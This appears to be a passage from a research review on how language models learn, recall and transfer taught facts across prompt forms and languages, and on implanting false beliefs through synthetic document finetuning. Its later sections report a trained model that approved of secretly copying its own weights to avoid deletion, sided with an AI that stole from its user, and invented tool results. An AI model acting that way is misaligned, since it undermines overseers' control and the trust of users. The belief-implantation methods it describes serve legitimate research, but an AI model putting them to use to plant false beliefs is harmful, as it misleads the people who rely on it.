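Practice helped even when its content was wrong or about something else. Jang and colleagues trained one model on practice text that gave every country another country's capital, and it later scored 63.9% on the list entry for the target facts. A model that practiced on currencies scored 90.0%. These practice texts used fewer request forms and differed in length, so the two scores are hard to compare with each other or with 97.7%. Neither kind of practice contained anything about the capital of X, so the model must have learned that from the statements, and practice then helped it use that knowledge to answer another form of request.

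Training on a few facts in varied forms improved recall of other facts. Jang and colleagues skipped the varied practice and instead wrote some of the target facts in the five forms during the second stage. When they wrote ten of the 1,000 facts this way, the score on the list entry for facts that appeared only as statements rose from 0.0% to 12.2%. The score reached 38.1% with 50 facts and 74.4% with 200. When they only reworded the statements of 50 facts, the score was 0.3%. An experimenter who varies the training text only by paraphrasing statements may therefore get no benefit on list entries.

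Practice helps with a rather narrow range of wordings, though. Scores for "X's capital is" and "X capital:" improved only a little, and the score for "The city that is the capital of X is" fell. The last few words of a request affected the score most. For the copy that had practised only on statements, changing the colon in "– Capital of X:" to "is" raised the score from 0.0% to 94.8%. Over a set of requests chosen in advance, the average score was 2% when only the last word matched the training statement and 97% when the last four did. Putting an unrelated 30-token passage before the request made little difference.

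The pattern also depends on the model. After practice with statements only, Llama-3.2-1B scored 4.8% on the list entry and Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 60.3%, presumably because Qwen's pre-training had already included more text of this kind. Both reached 99.7% after practice with five forms. The study used only small models that had not been trained as assistants. A large assistant model has practised on many request forms and may have much less trouble with a list entry.

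### What happens just before the answer

Each layer of a language model represents each token in a prompt as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The next layer computes its hidden states from these, and the model predicts the next token from the last layer's hidden state at the last token. Jang and colleagues use the term "context state" for the hidden state at the token immediately before the answer. In "The capital of X is", this is the state at "is", and in "– Capital of X:", it is the state at the colon.

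They first swapped this state at test time, in the copy that had practised only on statements:

1. They ran the model on "The capital of X is" and saved the context state at an early layer, the fourth of 24.
2. They ran the same model on "– Capital of X:" and replaced the state at the colon with the saved one.
3. They let the remaining layers finish the computation as usual.

Putting the model's internal state from the statement into the list entry raised its accuracy at naming the capital from 0.0% to 96.3%, among facts it could already complete as statements. The opposite swap, which put the state from the list entry into the statement, lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%. Using random numbers of the same overall size in place of the statement's state did not restore any correct answers.

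A state saved from a request about a different country worked almost as well (95.1%), and so did one from a request about a currency (94.6%). The model still produced the capital of the country in the prompt, so the swapped state did not supply the answer. It seems to prepare the later layers to look up the capital from the country's name.

The swap works partly because it turns the colon into "is", a change that also works when made directly in the prompt. At the fourth layer, even the state from "The weather today is" restored 73.4%, so most of the effect there comes from the last word. By the sixth layer, that state restored only about 2%, while states from requests about countries still restored 70% to 78%, so the useful state there contains more than the word "is".

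Swapping shows what the context state does once the model has learned a fact. To see whether it also matters during learning, Jang and colleagues changed it in the second stage of training. They calculated the average context state for each of several request forms, using only the practice facts, and subtracted the average for statements:

shift for a form = average state for that form − average state for statements.

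The researchers then trained the model on the target facts as ordinary statements. Just before each capital, they either left the context state at the fourth layer unchanged or added the shift for the list entry, the key-value form ("Capital of A:") or the question, choosing at random among these four options. The text stayed the same, but the model learned to produce the capital from states like those that other requests would later create.

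After training, they stopped adding shifts and tested the model normally. Accuracy on "The capital of X:", a form they had not used to calculate any shift, was 94.3% after training with the calculated shifts, 10.0% with random shifts and 2.4% with none. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the corresponding figures were 99.3%, 72.2% and 48.2%, so almost any disturbance helped that model somewhat. Accuracy on the plain statement stayed at about 99%.

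This suggests how practice with several request forms works. After such practice, a list entry and a statement about the same fact lead to similar context states in the later layers, but these states diverge after practice with statements alone. If the states are similar, a model that learns to produce a capital from one can also produce it from the other.

### Facts that frontier models can complete but not answer

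Pythia-410M is very different from the models people use. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar gap in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 2,150 real facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article up to where the fact appears and had it complete the sentence or answer a question placed there. To test whether the model could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the article, two in the direction of the original sentence and two in reverse.

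GPT-5 had stored 95% of the facts by this measure but could recall only 62% without reasoning first. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro were 98% and 72%. Some of the gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded at either of the two tasks with the article, but as recalled only if it succeeded on all four questions. Still, GPT-5 missed 17% of its stored facts on the questions in the original direction alone. The article may also have helped the model guess some answers. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts, but testing invented facts would have shown whether the model was still guessing.

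Facts from rarely visited pages were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of them and 99.5% of the facts from the most popular pages, but it recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from rarely visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the most popular ones. At least in large models, the link Kandpal and colleagues found between accuracy and the number of relevant documents may have more to do with retrieval than it seemed. Popular facts also tend to appear in many wordings, which helped in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies.

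Reverse questions were harder for nearly all the models when they had to produce the answer, but no harder in a multiple-choice test. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and fail only to recall it. The multiple-choice result has another possible explanation. If the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and Oasis is one of the options, the model can start from "Oasis" in the prompt and use the link from Oasis to the club. Lampinen and colleagues did not show the options to their model, which may be why it could not pick out the right name.

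Letting the model reason before it answers also helped. Models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions shrank from 9 points to 2, perhaps because the model wrote out candidate names as it reasoned and could then check them in the forward direction.

Calderon and colleagues seem to contradict Jang and colleagues on one point. In 104 statistical tests, they found no significant difference between questions close to Wikipedia's wording and more conversational ones. But both versions were ordinary questions, a form that is very common in these models' training. The tests also compared overall success rates, so the differences would have cancelled out if some facts failed only in one wording and about as many failed only in the other.

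### What a wrong answer leaves open

A model that fails to recall a fact in one request form may still have learned it. If an experimenter had taught Pythia-410M the 1,000 capitals as statements and tested it only with list entries, it would have scored 0.0%, even though it had learned nearly every fact. Experimenters should at least test the training form too, and then change the request a little at a time, beginning with its last words.

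If the model succeeds only in the training form, a good next step is to have it practice the new form on unrelated facts. This practice cannot teach it the capital of X, so if it then gives the capital when prompted with a list entry, it had learned the capital from the statements. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia articles, and it did badly on exam-style questions. Practice might be worth trying on models like this one, since some of the missing answers may have been in the weights.

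Practice does not fix every recall failure. Berglund and colleagues included facts in both orders, but models still failed at reversals. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, practice on questions did not help after the model had memorised a single version, because it had tied the employer to the earlier sentences and not to the name. In Jang and colleagues' statements, the model could tie the capital only to the country, which may be why it recalled those facts so easily. Mehri and Schütze (2026) found in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* that models can recall some facts well and still fail to build on them when learning something new.

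## Do facts stay in the language or prompt in which they were learned?

A model that has learned a capital from statements may fail to give it in a list entry. Changing the language alters far more of a request than its last few words, so the model might be even less able to use the fact in another language. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, use the term "compartmentalization" for when a model treats different presentations of the same content, such as languages, document formats or programming languages, as partly or wholly separate. In the worst case, the model stores a full copy of the content for each presentation. Each copy is then trained on only its own share of the text, and the copies take up weights that could have stored something else.

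### Eight copies of English

Natural languages differ in script, grammar and subject matter all at once, which makes it hard to say what keeps their facts apart. Howe and Wingate removed every difference except one. A model reads text as a series of token numbers, and their vocabulary had V = 16,384 tokens. To write a text in compartment j, they shifted every number:

token t in compartment j = t + jV.

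If "apple" is token 500 in compartment 0, it is 16,884 in compartment 1 and 33,268 in compartment 2. The text has the same statistics in every compartment, so a model could in principle learn everything once. But the model starts training with no information that tokens 500 and 16,884 mean the same thing.

The models had between 1.1 million and 984 million weights and were trained on about 131 billion tokens of web text, divided evenly among the compartments. The slowdown is the number of training steps a model needs to reach a given loss on unseen text, divided by the number an ordinary model needs. With eight compartments, a model whose ordinary version has 41.9 million weights needed 5.0 times as many steps to reach a loss of 4.5. Eight copies that shared nothing would each learn from an eighth of the data, so the worst slowdown is roughly eightfold. Models with more compartments also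 ended with a higher loss, which suggests that the copies were competing for space.

A merged solution exists, but ordinary training doesn't reach it from a random start. When Howe and Wingate gave each token, such as "apple", the same starting values in every compartment, the slowdown disappeared.

Adding translations to the training data helped only in some cases. Each added example contained the same text twice in a row, in two different compartments. The models quickly learned to predict the second half almost perfectly, but for most numbers of compartments their loss on ordinary text did not improve. A model can apparently translate a sentence and still store its content separately in each compartment. In a model with 14.7 million weights, the translations helped only when there were eight compartments. In the largest model, they helped with eight compartments once half of the data consisted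 of translation pairs, but with two compartments more pairs made the result slightly worse.

These experiments all pretrained small models from random weights. A multilingual assistant, by contrast, starts fine-tuning with whatever links between languages it formed in pretraining, so the slowdown doesn't predict how far a newly taught fact will spread in it. Most of the experiments used a single seed, although the main pattern recurred across model sizes.

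Howe and Wingate's method for natural data may travel better. It compares three training runs:

1. one presentation only;
2. both presentations, with the usual shared tokens;
3. both presentations, with a separate set of tokens for each.

If the second run does about as well as the first, the model shares what it learns across presentations. If the second run does about as well as the third, the model shares little, and if it does worse than the third, the presentations interfere with each other. For English and Chinese Wikipedia, the second run of a model with 87 million weights did much closer to the third run than to the first.

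Training on two formats in one language gave a worse result. Howe and Wingate invented 15,000 people and wrote each of their attributes in ten phrasings, both in biographies and as question-answer pairs. A model with 35 million weights that trained only on biographies could complete 83.8% of the facts in a biography. When it trained on both formats, it completed 51.5% if the formats used separate tokens and 18.8% if they shared tokens (averages over three seeds). Recall on the questions was close to 100% whenever the training included them. Mixing in questions had helped in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. The results may differ because of limited capacity, since Howe and Wingate chose the number of people so that the model could not easily memorise them all.

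### Invented facts in two languages

Gaber and colleagues used the doses of their invented facts to put a number on sharing between languages. They fitted the equation

accuracy in A = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B,

where N_A and N_B are the number of times a fact appeared in languages A and B. The ratio β_B/β_A is the value of an appearance in the other language, relative to one in the language of the question. The table gives this ratio as a percentage, averaged over both directions.

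| Training text | 360 million weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 0.9% | 5.9% |
| English and Russian | 1.9% | not tested |
| Two copies of English with separate tokens | −2.6% | −1.5% |
| English and Arabic written with English words | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| English and Russian written with English words | 23.3% | not tested |

At 0.9%, a thousand appearances in Arabic have about the same effect as nine in English. This conversion is rough because it assumes a straight line, while accuracy rises quickly with the first appearances and then levels off. The slightly negative values are noise around zero.

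The third row shows the results of repeating Howe and Wingate's method with two compartments, with no sign that facts cross between them. Different tokens are therefore enough to keep facts apart, even when the grammar and subject matter are identical. Giving matching tokens the same starting values raised the ratio to 78.6%, so the link weakened during training but mostly survived.

For the last two rows, Gaber and colleagues replaced each Arabic or Russian word with an English one from a dictionary and kept the original word order and grammar. When they shuffled the Arabic dictionary, the ratio fell to 3.0%, and when they instead spelled the Arabic in Latin letters, it was −0.3%. Shared tokens seem to help only if they also share a meaning. Even with the correct dictionary, most of the value of the Arabic text did not carry over to English questions.

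Facts transfer between languages more easily when the languages share names. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained tiny models on the birth and death dates and places of invented people, in two artificial languages. The languages shared only the tokens for people, cities and years. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy within a language, but their accuracy across languages ranged from 40% to 100%. Accuracy across languages was higher in models whose hidden states for the same fact were more similar in both languages (a correlation of 0.97 across training runs).

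Blum and colleagues found that the model's internal states for the two languages separate when the language is easy to recognise and helps to predict the answer, as when Spanish texts mention more Spanish cities. Transfer between the languages improved when they added facts so that each city occurred equally often in both, even when no fact appeared in both. An experimenter who gives the English facts English-sounding answers may therefore make transfer harder without noticing.

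### Teaching a model that already knows the languages

The figures are much higher for fine-tuning, which starts from a model that can already translate. In *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (March 2025) taught GPT-4o-mini 100 invented question-answer pairs about the future. One question is how people track their health in 2048, and the answer is "genetic analytics". The pairs were taught in one language and tested with reworded questions in 17 languages. After training in English, the model answered 97% of the questions correctly in English and 19% in Zulu.

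The base model consistently failed these questions, so most of the 19% probably comes from training on the facts. But failed transfer explains only part of the missing 78 points. Even when the facts were taught directly in low-resource languages such as Zulu, accuracy levelled off at around 80%, compared with more than 90% in languages with plenty of training text. When a model was taught conflicting answers in English and Turkmen and then asked in Danish, 90% of its replies followed the English version.

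Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models on TOFU's fictitious authors in English, then tested them in English, French, German, Spanish and Italian. The models did best in English, but they had also done best in English before the training, so it is better to compare the gain over the base model in each language than the final scores. Oji and colleagues found that only a small fraction of their model's English knowledge transferred to Persian, and that facts about Persian subjects transferred even less often than general ones.

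For real facts, the best-known test is ECLeKTic, which Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, built from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. One such article is about Tobias Meister, who dubs Brad Pitt in German. They wrote 384 questions, translated each into the other 11 languages, and computed two scores. The overall score is the share of all cases in which a model is right both in the source language and in the language of the question. The transfer score counts only the facts that the model knows in the source language:

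transfer score = cases right in both languages / cases right in the source language.

Gemini 2.0 Pro had an overall score of 41.6% and a transfer score of 65.0%. GPT-4o had the highest transfer score, 67.0%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better, but increasing size alone did not seem to fix poor transfer. In the Qwen 2.5 family, overall scores kept rising with size, while transfer scores improved by only about seven points between the 14-billion-parameter model and the largest one.

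Transfer was much easier between languages with the same script. Indonesian, which uses the Latin alphabet but is unrelated to German or French, did as well as they did. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, transfer ranged from 23.5% (Portuguese to Japanese) to 100% (German to Indonesian). The advantage of a shared script fits with the importance of shared tokens in Gaber and colleagues' models. ECLeKTic depends on the assumption that a fact missing from, say, the Korean Wikipedia is also rare in the rest of a model's Korean training text. If this is wrong for some facts, the true transfer is lower than the scores.

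### Keeping a fact inside the prompt on purpose

Some researchers want a fact to stay in its context. SDF needs a new training run for every false claim or set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger tried to replace these runs with a single model that would accept any claim in its prompt. Each of their training examples starts with a system block, the part of a prompt that normally holds a developer's instructions. The block contains one sentence stating the fact, inside a special tag, and is followed by a document that presupposes the fact. They masked the block, just as SDF masks its tag.

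They trained their main model, Qwen3-8B, on about 500 documents for each of 1,025 facts. Nearly 6% of the examples were chats, many of them with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact. Those chats used the original model's answers to teach the model to behave normally when it had no relevant fact to use.

Sutradhar and Roger tested the models on facts that were absent from training but stated in a tagged block in the prompt. They counted an answer only if it followed the fact and never mentioned the tag as its source. On simple questions, the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The models had therefore learned how to treat statements in the tag, rather than the tested facts themselves. The larger Qwen3.6-27B followed the fact in about 90% of its answers but usually mentioned the tag, and at most 20% of its answers followed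 the fact without doing so.

In the push-back test, a user asks whether the model is sure, then says that authoritative references state the opposite. The original model still asserted the false fact at the end of 0.6% of conversations, and the trained model did so in 47%. Further training that rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the tag raised this to 55%. SDF models trained on only the fact being tested still asserted it more often than either. The extra reward makes the results harder to interpret, because a model can earn it by learning not to mention the tag.

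Whether the model followed the false facts without the tag depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and on whether training included the chats. Sutradhar and Roger tried three learning rates. At the lowest, the model followed the false facts without the tag no more often than the original model did. At both higher rates, it began to follow them without the tag. When the chats were left out, the model followed the false facts without the tag 56% of the time even at the lowest rate, and 77% of the time at the highest. So stating the fact in the prompt during training does not by itself keep it out of the weights.

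They also looked for signs that the model internally marked the fact as false. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates hidden states from the middle layers into the words those states make more likely, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken" among the top ten. The original model averaged 0.53 such words just after a false fact in the tag and 0.007 after a true one. The trained model averaged 0.013 after a false fact and 0.010 after a true one.

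This is some evidence that the model was not privately rejecting the claim, but I would not lean on it heavily.

The training also cut the count from 1.74 to about 0.3 for false statements placed in the system block outside the tag, so the model may have become less likely to flag falsehoods there in general. Before the extra reward training, the readout also did not predict which facts would survive push-back.

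### Absent, or present and unexpressed?

When a model scores near zero on a fact outside the training context, training may have changed nothing the model can use there, or the model may be able to give the answer but fail to give it when asked directly.

The simplest way to test whether a model has a fact it fails to give in another language is to add a cue that does not contain the answer. Goldman and colleagues did this with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had a transfer score of 62.3% on ECLeKTic without cues. A general hint to use knowledge from another language raised the score to 64.4%, naming the language raised it to 70.0%, and giving the title of the original article raised it to 75.8%. Naming the language does not reveal the answer, so the model had at least some of the facts it had failed to give. The title is a worse cue because it can be the answer, as when the question is who dubs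 Brad Pitt and the article is titled "Tobias Meister". With the source text in the prompt, the score was 96.0%, so trouble understanding the questions explains little of the gap.

Other cues also improve recall. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that adding the subject's English name to a question substantially improves recall. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) found that routing questions through other languages recovered ECLeKTic facts that direct questions missed. The method also improved recall of facts that Wikipedia covers in every language tested, so part of the benefit is a general improvement in recall.

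A cue can also recover very little. In *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual* (Kang and Kim, 2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite scored 78.1% on questions about Korea asked in Korean and 67.6% on the same questions in English translation. Telling it to think in Korean and answer in English raised the English score to 69.3%, which closed less than a fifth of the gap. The model may be unable to retrieve the remaining facts from English, or the instruction may be too weak a cue. Cues can therefore show that a model has a fact, but not that it lacks one.

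A model's own reasoning can cue it to recall something it has learned. In *Skill Issue*, Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) had small models play Nim, a game with a known winning strategy. Two of the three models mentioned the strategy much less often in Arabic and Hebrew, and most of their mentions in those languages came from the few games in which the model switched to a Latin script while reasoning. The study tested a skill, but a taught fact could surface in the same way.

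A model can answer correctly in another language without the languages sharing one copy of the fact, because it may translate the question into English, recall the answer there and translate it back. To find out what the languages share in the weights, experimenters need measurements like Howe and Wingate's slowdown or a comparison of hidden states. Gaber and colleagues' ratio comes from direct multiple-choice questions, so on its own it could miss a fact that the model has learned but doesn't express. For the two copies of English, however, they also compared the lists of numbers that represent each token and found no correspondence between matching tokens, so a hidden link between those copies is unlikely.

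Practice on unrelated material is another test, as it was for request forms. Chua and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on general text that mixed several languages narrowed the gaps between languages, even when the text was not about the tested subjects. If such practice raised the Zulu score for facts taught in English but not for control facts, the model must already have stored the taught facts in a form it could learn to use in Zulu.

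Reading the wrong answers before running any of these tests can reveal scoring errors. *PolyFact* (2026) describes models that give the right answer in English when the question is in another language with the same script. A scorer that accepts only the target language will count these answers as missing facts.

When Sutradhar and Roger's model stopped following a false fact without the tag, the fact might have been missing from the weights, or stored there but dependent on the tag. For facts tied to a prompt, it is still unclear which explanation is right. One test would be to train the model briefly on the same facts without the tag and see whether it learns them faster than control facts. This would be more informative than prompting the model with an empty tag, because their chats had trained it to answer normally when the tag was empty.

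## Do models reason and act on a fact they were taught?

A fact that a model learns from many documents can easily transfer to other languages. Slocum and colleagues trained models on English documents only, and the models gave the false answer in four other languages about as often as in English. But the questions asked for the fact directly, and a model might not use the fact in a task that doesn't ask for it. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450 °F might give that temperature in all five languages and still write oven software that bakes cakes at 350 °F.

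### Stating a fact and using it

O'Neill and colleagues wrote five types of question about each of their invented facts. The table describes one of each type for Zorvathine, the invented metal that melts in the cold.

| Type | What the question asks | Required answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | How the metal changes between solid and liquid | It becomes liquid at temperatures under −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What the metal does once it is colder than −10 °C | It turns liquid |
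| Application | How to melt a solid piece of it | By chilling it to under −10 °C |
| Composition | Whether a vessel made of it could store liquid nitrogen | No, because nitrogen that cold would melt the vessel |
| Counterfactual | How its reaction to cold differs from that of normal metals | Cold makes it melt |

They graded every answer twice. Strict grading accepts only the conclusion that the question asks for. Lenient grading also accepts an answer that gives the relevant fact without answering the question. If a model replies to the question about the vessel that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C, it passes the lenient grading and fails the strict one. The difference is the accuracy gap:

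accuracy gap = lenient accuracy − strict accuracy.

If 80 of 100 answers pass lenient grading and 53 pass strict grading, the gap is 27 points. In those 27 answers, the model stated the fact but did not reach the conclusion. A small gap is a good sign only if strict accuracy is high, because a model that has learned nothing fails both gradings and also has a gap near zero.

The gap was 26 to 28 points after training on a repeated statement and 3 to 4 points after training on varied examples. The results were similar for models with 4 and 8 billion weights and, in the smaller model, for LoRA and full fine-tuning. Training on varied examples also gave higher strict accuracy on the application, composition and counterfactual questions, so the gap did not narrow merely because the model stopped stating the fact.

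Some of the varied examples, though, spelled out a consequence of the fact, so the training text might have contained the conclusions being tested. O'Neill and colleagues therefore trained models on 24 examples that only recalled or reworded the fact. This still cut the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points, over 32 facts and three seeds. Training for eight times as long on the repeated statement did not consistently improve results on the three harder question types. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on many wordings of the fact, and little of it from worked examples or extra training.

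### Twenty facts in a row

Keeping a model up to date means teaching it many facts, one after another. O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B twenty facts in sequence, merging each LoRA add-on into the weights before starting the next. They then tested the first nineteen, using strict grading and leaving out the counterfactual questions. Accuracy was 1% when they had taught every fact as a repeated statement and 46% when they had taught every fact through varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

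They also tried distillation, in which a copy of the model reads the fact in its prompt and the model in training learns to match the copy's predictions without that prompt. Accuracy on the earlier facts was 13% when the copy wrote the practice answers. When the model in training wrote the answers and the copy supplied only word probabilities, accuracy was 27% or 31%, depending on how they measured the mismatch between the two models' predictions. All three versions used the varied prompts but did worse than ordinary training on the varied examples.

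The 1% does not mean that the earlier facts had vanished from the weights. In 54 cases (each case is one fact in one run), a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about the fact. In the median case, the model still kept 69% of the increase that training had produced in the log-probability of the fact's statement. Of the wrong answers in these cases, 69% contained material from a fact taught later. Newer facts seem to have displaced older ones in the models' answers, and the extent depended mainly on the kind of text used to teach the newer facts.

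Some of the loss may come from a general decline in the model's abilities. After twenty rounds of training on varied examples, its average on a small set of general tests had fallen from 81.0% to 62.3%. Its strict accuracy at using a new invented fact given in the prompt had also fallen, from 83.3% to 73.9%. A model that reasons less well will fail more composition questions even if it remembers the fact. The repeated statement also changed the weights more than the varied examples did over the same number of training steps, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting. O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this when comparing the two kinds of text, so variety may not be the only reason for the 46%.

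### Implanting false claims by prompt, edit or document

Slocum and colleagues asked more of a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, from four classes:

- events after the end of the training data, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025;
- events before it, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022;
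- subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane;
- egregious falsehoods, such as the inverse cube law of gravity.

The researchers compared three ways of implanting each claim: a persuasive system prompt, SDF, and direct editing of the weights with a method called AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit treats some of the model's matrices as a store that links subjects to objects. For a subject such as the best temperature for baking a cake, it changes the weights so that the model's internal state for that subject leads to "450 °F" instead of "350 °F". This suits single-sentence facts, so the researchers had to break a description several paragraphs long into many separate edits.

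**Use in other tasks.** The tests of generality were practical tasks, questions about consequences, and Fermi estimates (rough calculations from a few assumptions, like the bakery's maintenance budget). Prompting and SDF led the models to favour the false claim in most of these answers, though less often for egregious claims in the practical tasks. Direct editing mostly failed, often implanting one part of a claim without the rest.

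In the test on the invented Fibonacci research, each model had to improve a trading program. The SDF model proposed modeling traders' unconscious attraction to Fibonacci price levels and cited Dr. Marconi's 2018 discovery. The prompted model did much the same, but the edited model used Fibonacci levels as an ordinary trading signal and left out the psychology. In another case, a false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

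Prompted and SDF models differed much more when someone challenged the claim. In one test, a second model argued against it for four turns, pointing out contradictions. SDF models usually kept to the claim, while prompted models often gave in. Some SDF models also tried to persuade the second model, using details from the synthetic documents.

Longer reasoning did not help the trained models find the error either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B and extended its reasoning to as many as about 1,200 tokens. No method of lengthening the reasoning consistently reduced agreement with the claims, and the model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. One response included the common advice to bake cakes at 350 °F but still gave the implanted 450 °F as its answer.

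Even when the researchers put a notice on every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, the model's belief weakened only for egregious claims. But when they trained the model on chats in which the system prompt told it to pretend that the claim was true, it stopped following the claim once they removed the prompt.

**Internal states.** A truth probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden state and predicts whether a statement is true. Slocum and colleagues trained one on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted claims. After either prompting or SDF, the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most egregious claims.

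For a harder test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single Llama 3.1 8B model, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained probes specifically to catch the false ones. Each probe trained on 59 of the 60 facts and then classified the one left out. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all the SDF claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Catching a claim does not prove that the model disbelieves it, because a probe can detect side effects of the training text. One probe relied partly on how normal a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

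None of these tests can replace the others. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find the error in a text. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that this is the central difficulty of the field. Language models have collections of belief-like tendencies rather than well-defined beliefs that a researcher could look up, so how much a result shows depends on which behaviour the researcher measured.

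### What the generality scores count

The scoring makes these results look stronger than they are. The base model already favoured many of the false claims about events after the end of its training data, so a high score on those claims is not a large gain over the base model. The other three classes are better evidence.

Slocum and colleagues also dropped answers that the judge found ambiguous, which matters a lot in practical tasks. If a model writes 100 programs for smart ovens, 20 of them might set a baking temperature for cakes, and 18 of those might set it to 450 °F. The other 80 programs are dropped, so the score is 90%, although the false claim shows up in only 18 of the 100 programs. The score measures how often a model uses the false claim rather than the true one when it uses either, but it doesn't measure how often the fact enters the task.

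Sutradhar and Roger avoided this problem by dividing by the total number of fact-question pairs. On practical tasks, the 25 models that had each learned one fact through SDF still followed the false fact as their own knowledge more often than the model that read facts from a tag, so dropped answers alone don't explain SDF's success. Most egregious facts were also hard to implant in their experiments.

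### Where the facts did not spread

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found much narrower effects. Synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of a model's answers to directly related questions, but not its answers to tangential questions or its behaviour in practical tasks. Fine-tuning on political conversations in the same study did affect a practical task, so the researchers suggest that stated preferences carry over to actions more readily than facts from documents do.

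That comparison is somewhat unfair, because some facts bear more directly on a task than others. A program that controls an oven needs a temperature, so a model that was taught the wrong one has to either use it or contradict it. Learning something bad about factory farming doesn't dictate a particular answer in most tasks, and a reasonable person could believe everything in the documents and still act as before.

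A small probing study tested whether training a model on false claims changes how it represents related statements. It used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and three claims: a set of wrong baking instructions, the discovery of a new dwarf planet, and the idea that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are. Each claim had 20 related statements that should be more likely if the claim were true. A truth probe scored each statement from 0 to 1, and the table shows how the average score changed after training.

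| Claim | 3 billion weights: claim | 3 billion weights: related statements | 8 billion weights: claim | 8 billion weights: related statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| Dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Mathematics | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

In the larger model, only the claim about mathematics clearly affected the scores for related statements. The smaller model's scores for unrelated control statements shifted too, so some of the changes in its scores may have nothing to do with the claims.

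The smallest numbers in the table are probably not meaningful. Training on false claims also made the probe worse at separating plainly true statements from plainly false ones. In the larger model, the gap between the two groups' average scores fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78, and training on ordinary mathematics text lowered it to 0.75. Some of the related statements follow only loosely from the claim. One is that schools updated their science curricula in 2025. A new dwarf planet makes that slightly more likely at best, so a model that barely changes its estimate may be right.

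*Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* describes an experiment in which Qwen3-32B learned from 6,903 documents that the invented Machine Cognition Consortium had declared certain "long-horizon" language models to be moral persons in 2027. The trained model scored highly on most of the tests that Slocum and colleagues had designed. On 50 questions about an AI that had stolen from its user and complained of unpaid work, it sided with the AI in 38% of its answers, while the base model almost never did. Putting the description of the Consortium's findings in the base model's prompt had an even larger effect.

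An auditing program then put the trained and base models through longer role-plays of up to 30 turns. In an interview about the welfare of AI systems, the trained model called itself a moral person and approved of secretly copying its own weights to avoid deletion. The documents had applied the finding to eleven other systems, so the model was wrong to extend it to itself. But it behaved much like the base model in five workplace scenarios, including one where it had to delete an AI system that had expressed a wish to go on existing. A further scenario was hard to interpret because the trained model kept inventing the results of software tools. Each scenario had only four or five runs per model, so the audit could have missed modest changes.

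One conversation suggests that the trained model had learned the fact but used it only when the right phrase prompted it. A user asked whether it was fine to delete an annoying language model for good, and the trained model raised no objection. When the user added that the annoying model was a "long-horizon agent", the trained model's reasoning brought up the Consortium and considered whether deletion might resemble ending a person's life.

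### Why the results disagree

**Diversity of the training text** strongly affects whether a model can use a fact. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different instructions used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents paraphrased a single description. Answers to direct questions were about equally good at every level of diversity, but scores on tasks, consequences and Fermi estimates rose substantially as diversity increased. This matches what O'Neill and colleagues found with 24 short examples. An experimenter who asks only direct questions therefore cannot tell a good training text from a poor one.

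But a lack of diversity doesn't explain the weak results well, because the documents about the Consortium ranged from industry articles to patent claims. The probing study used three claims from the earlier SDF work, with 40,000 to 80,000 documents for each claim.

Plausibility also affects whether a claim takes hold. Egregious claims did worst in nearly every test by Slocum and colleagues, and they depended more on having many distinct documents. Cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the same amount of training, lowered agreement with one egregious claim on open questions from 80% to 50%, while more plausible claims survived such cuts.

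Plausibility predicts less well how far a claim spreads once the model has accepted it. In the larger Llama model, the absurd claim about mathematics had the largest effect on related statements. The claim about the dwarf planet did not make related statements more likely, even though the probe had scored it 0.85 before any training. The Consortium's report was easy to implant but made little difference in the workplace scenarios.

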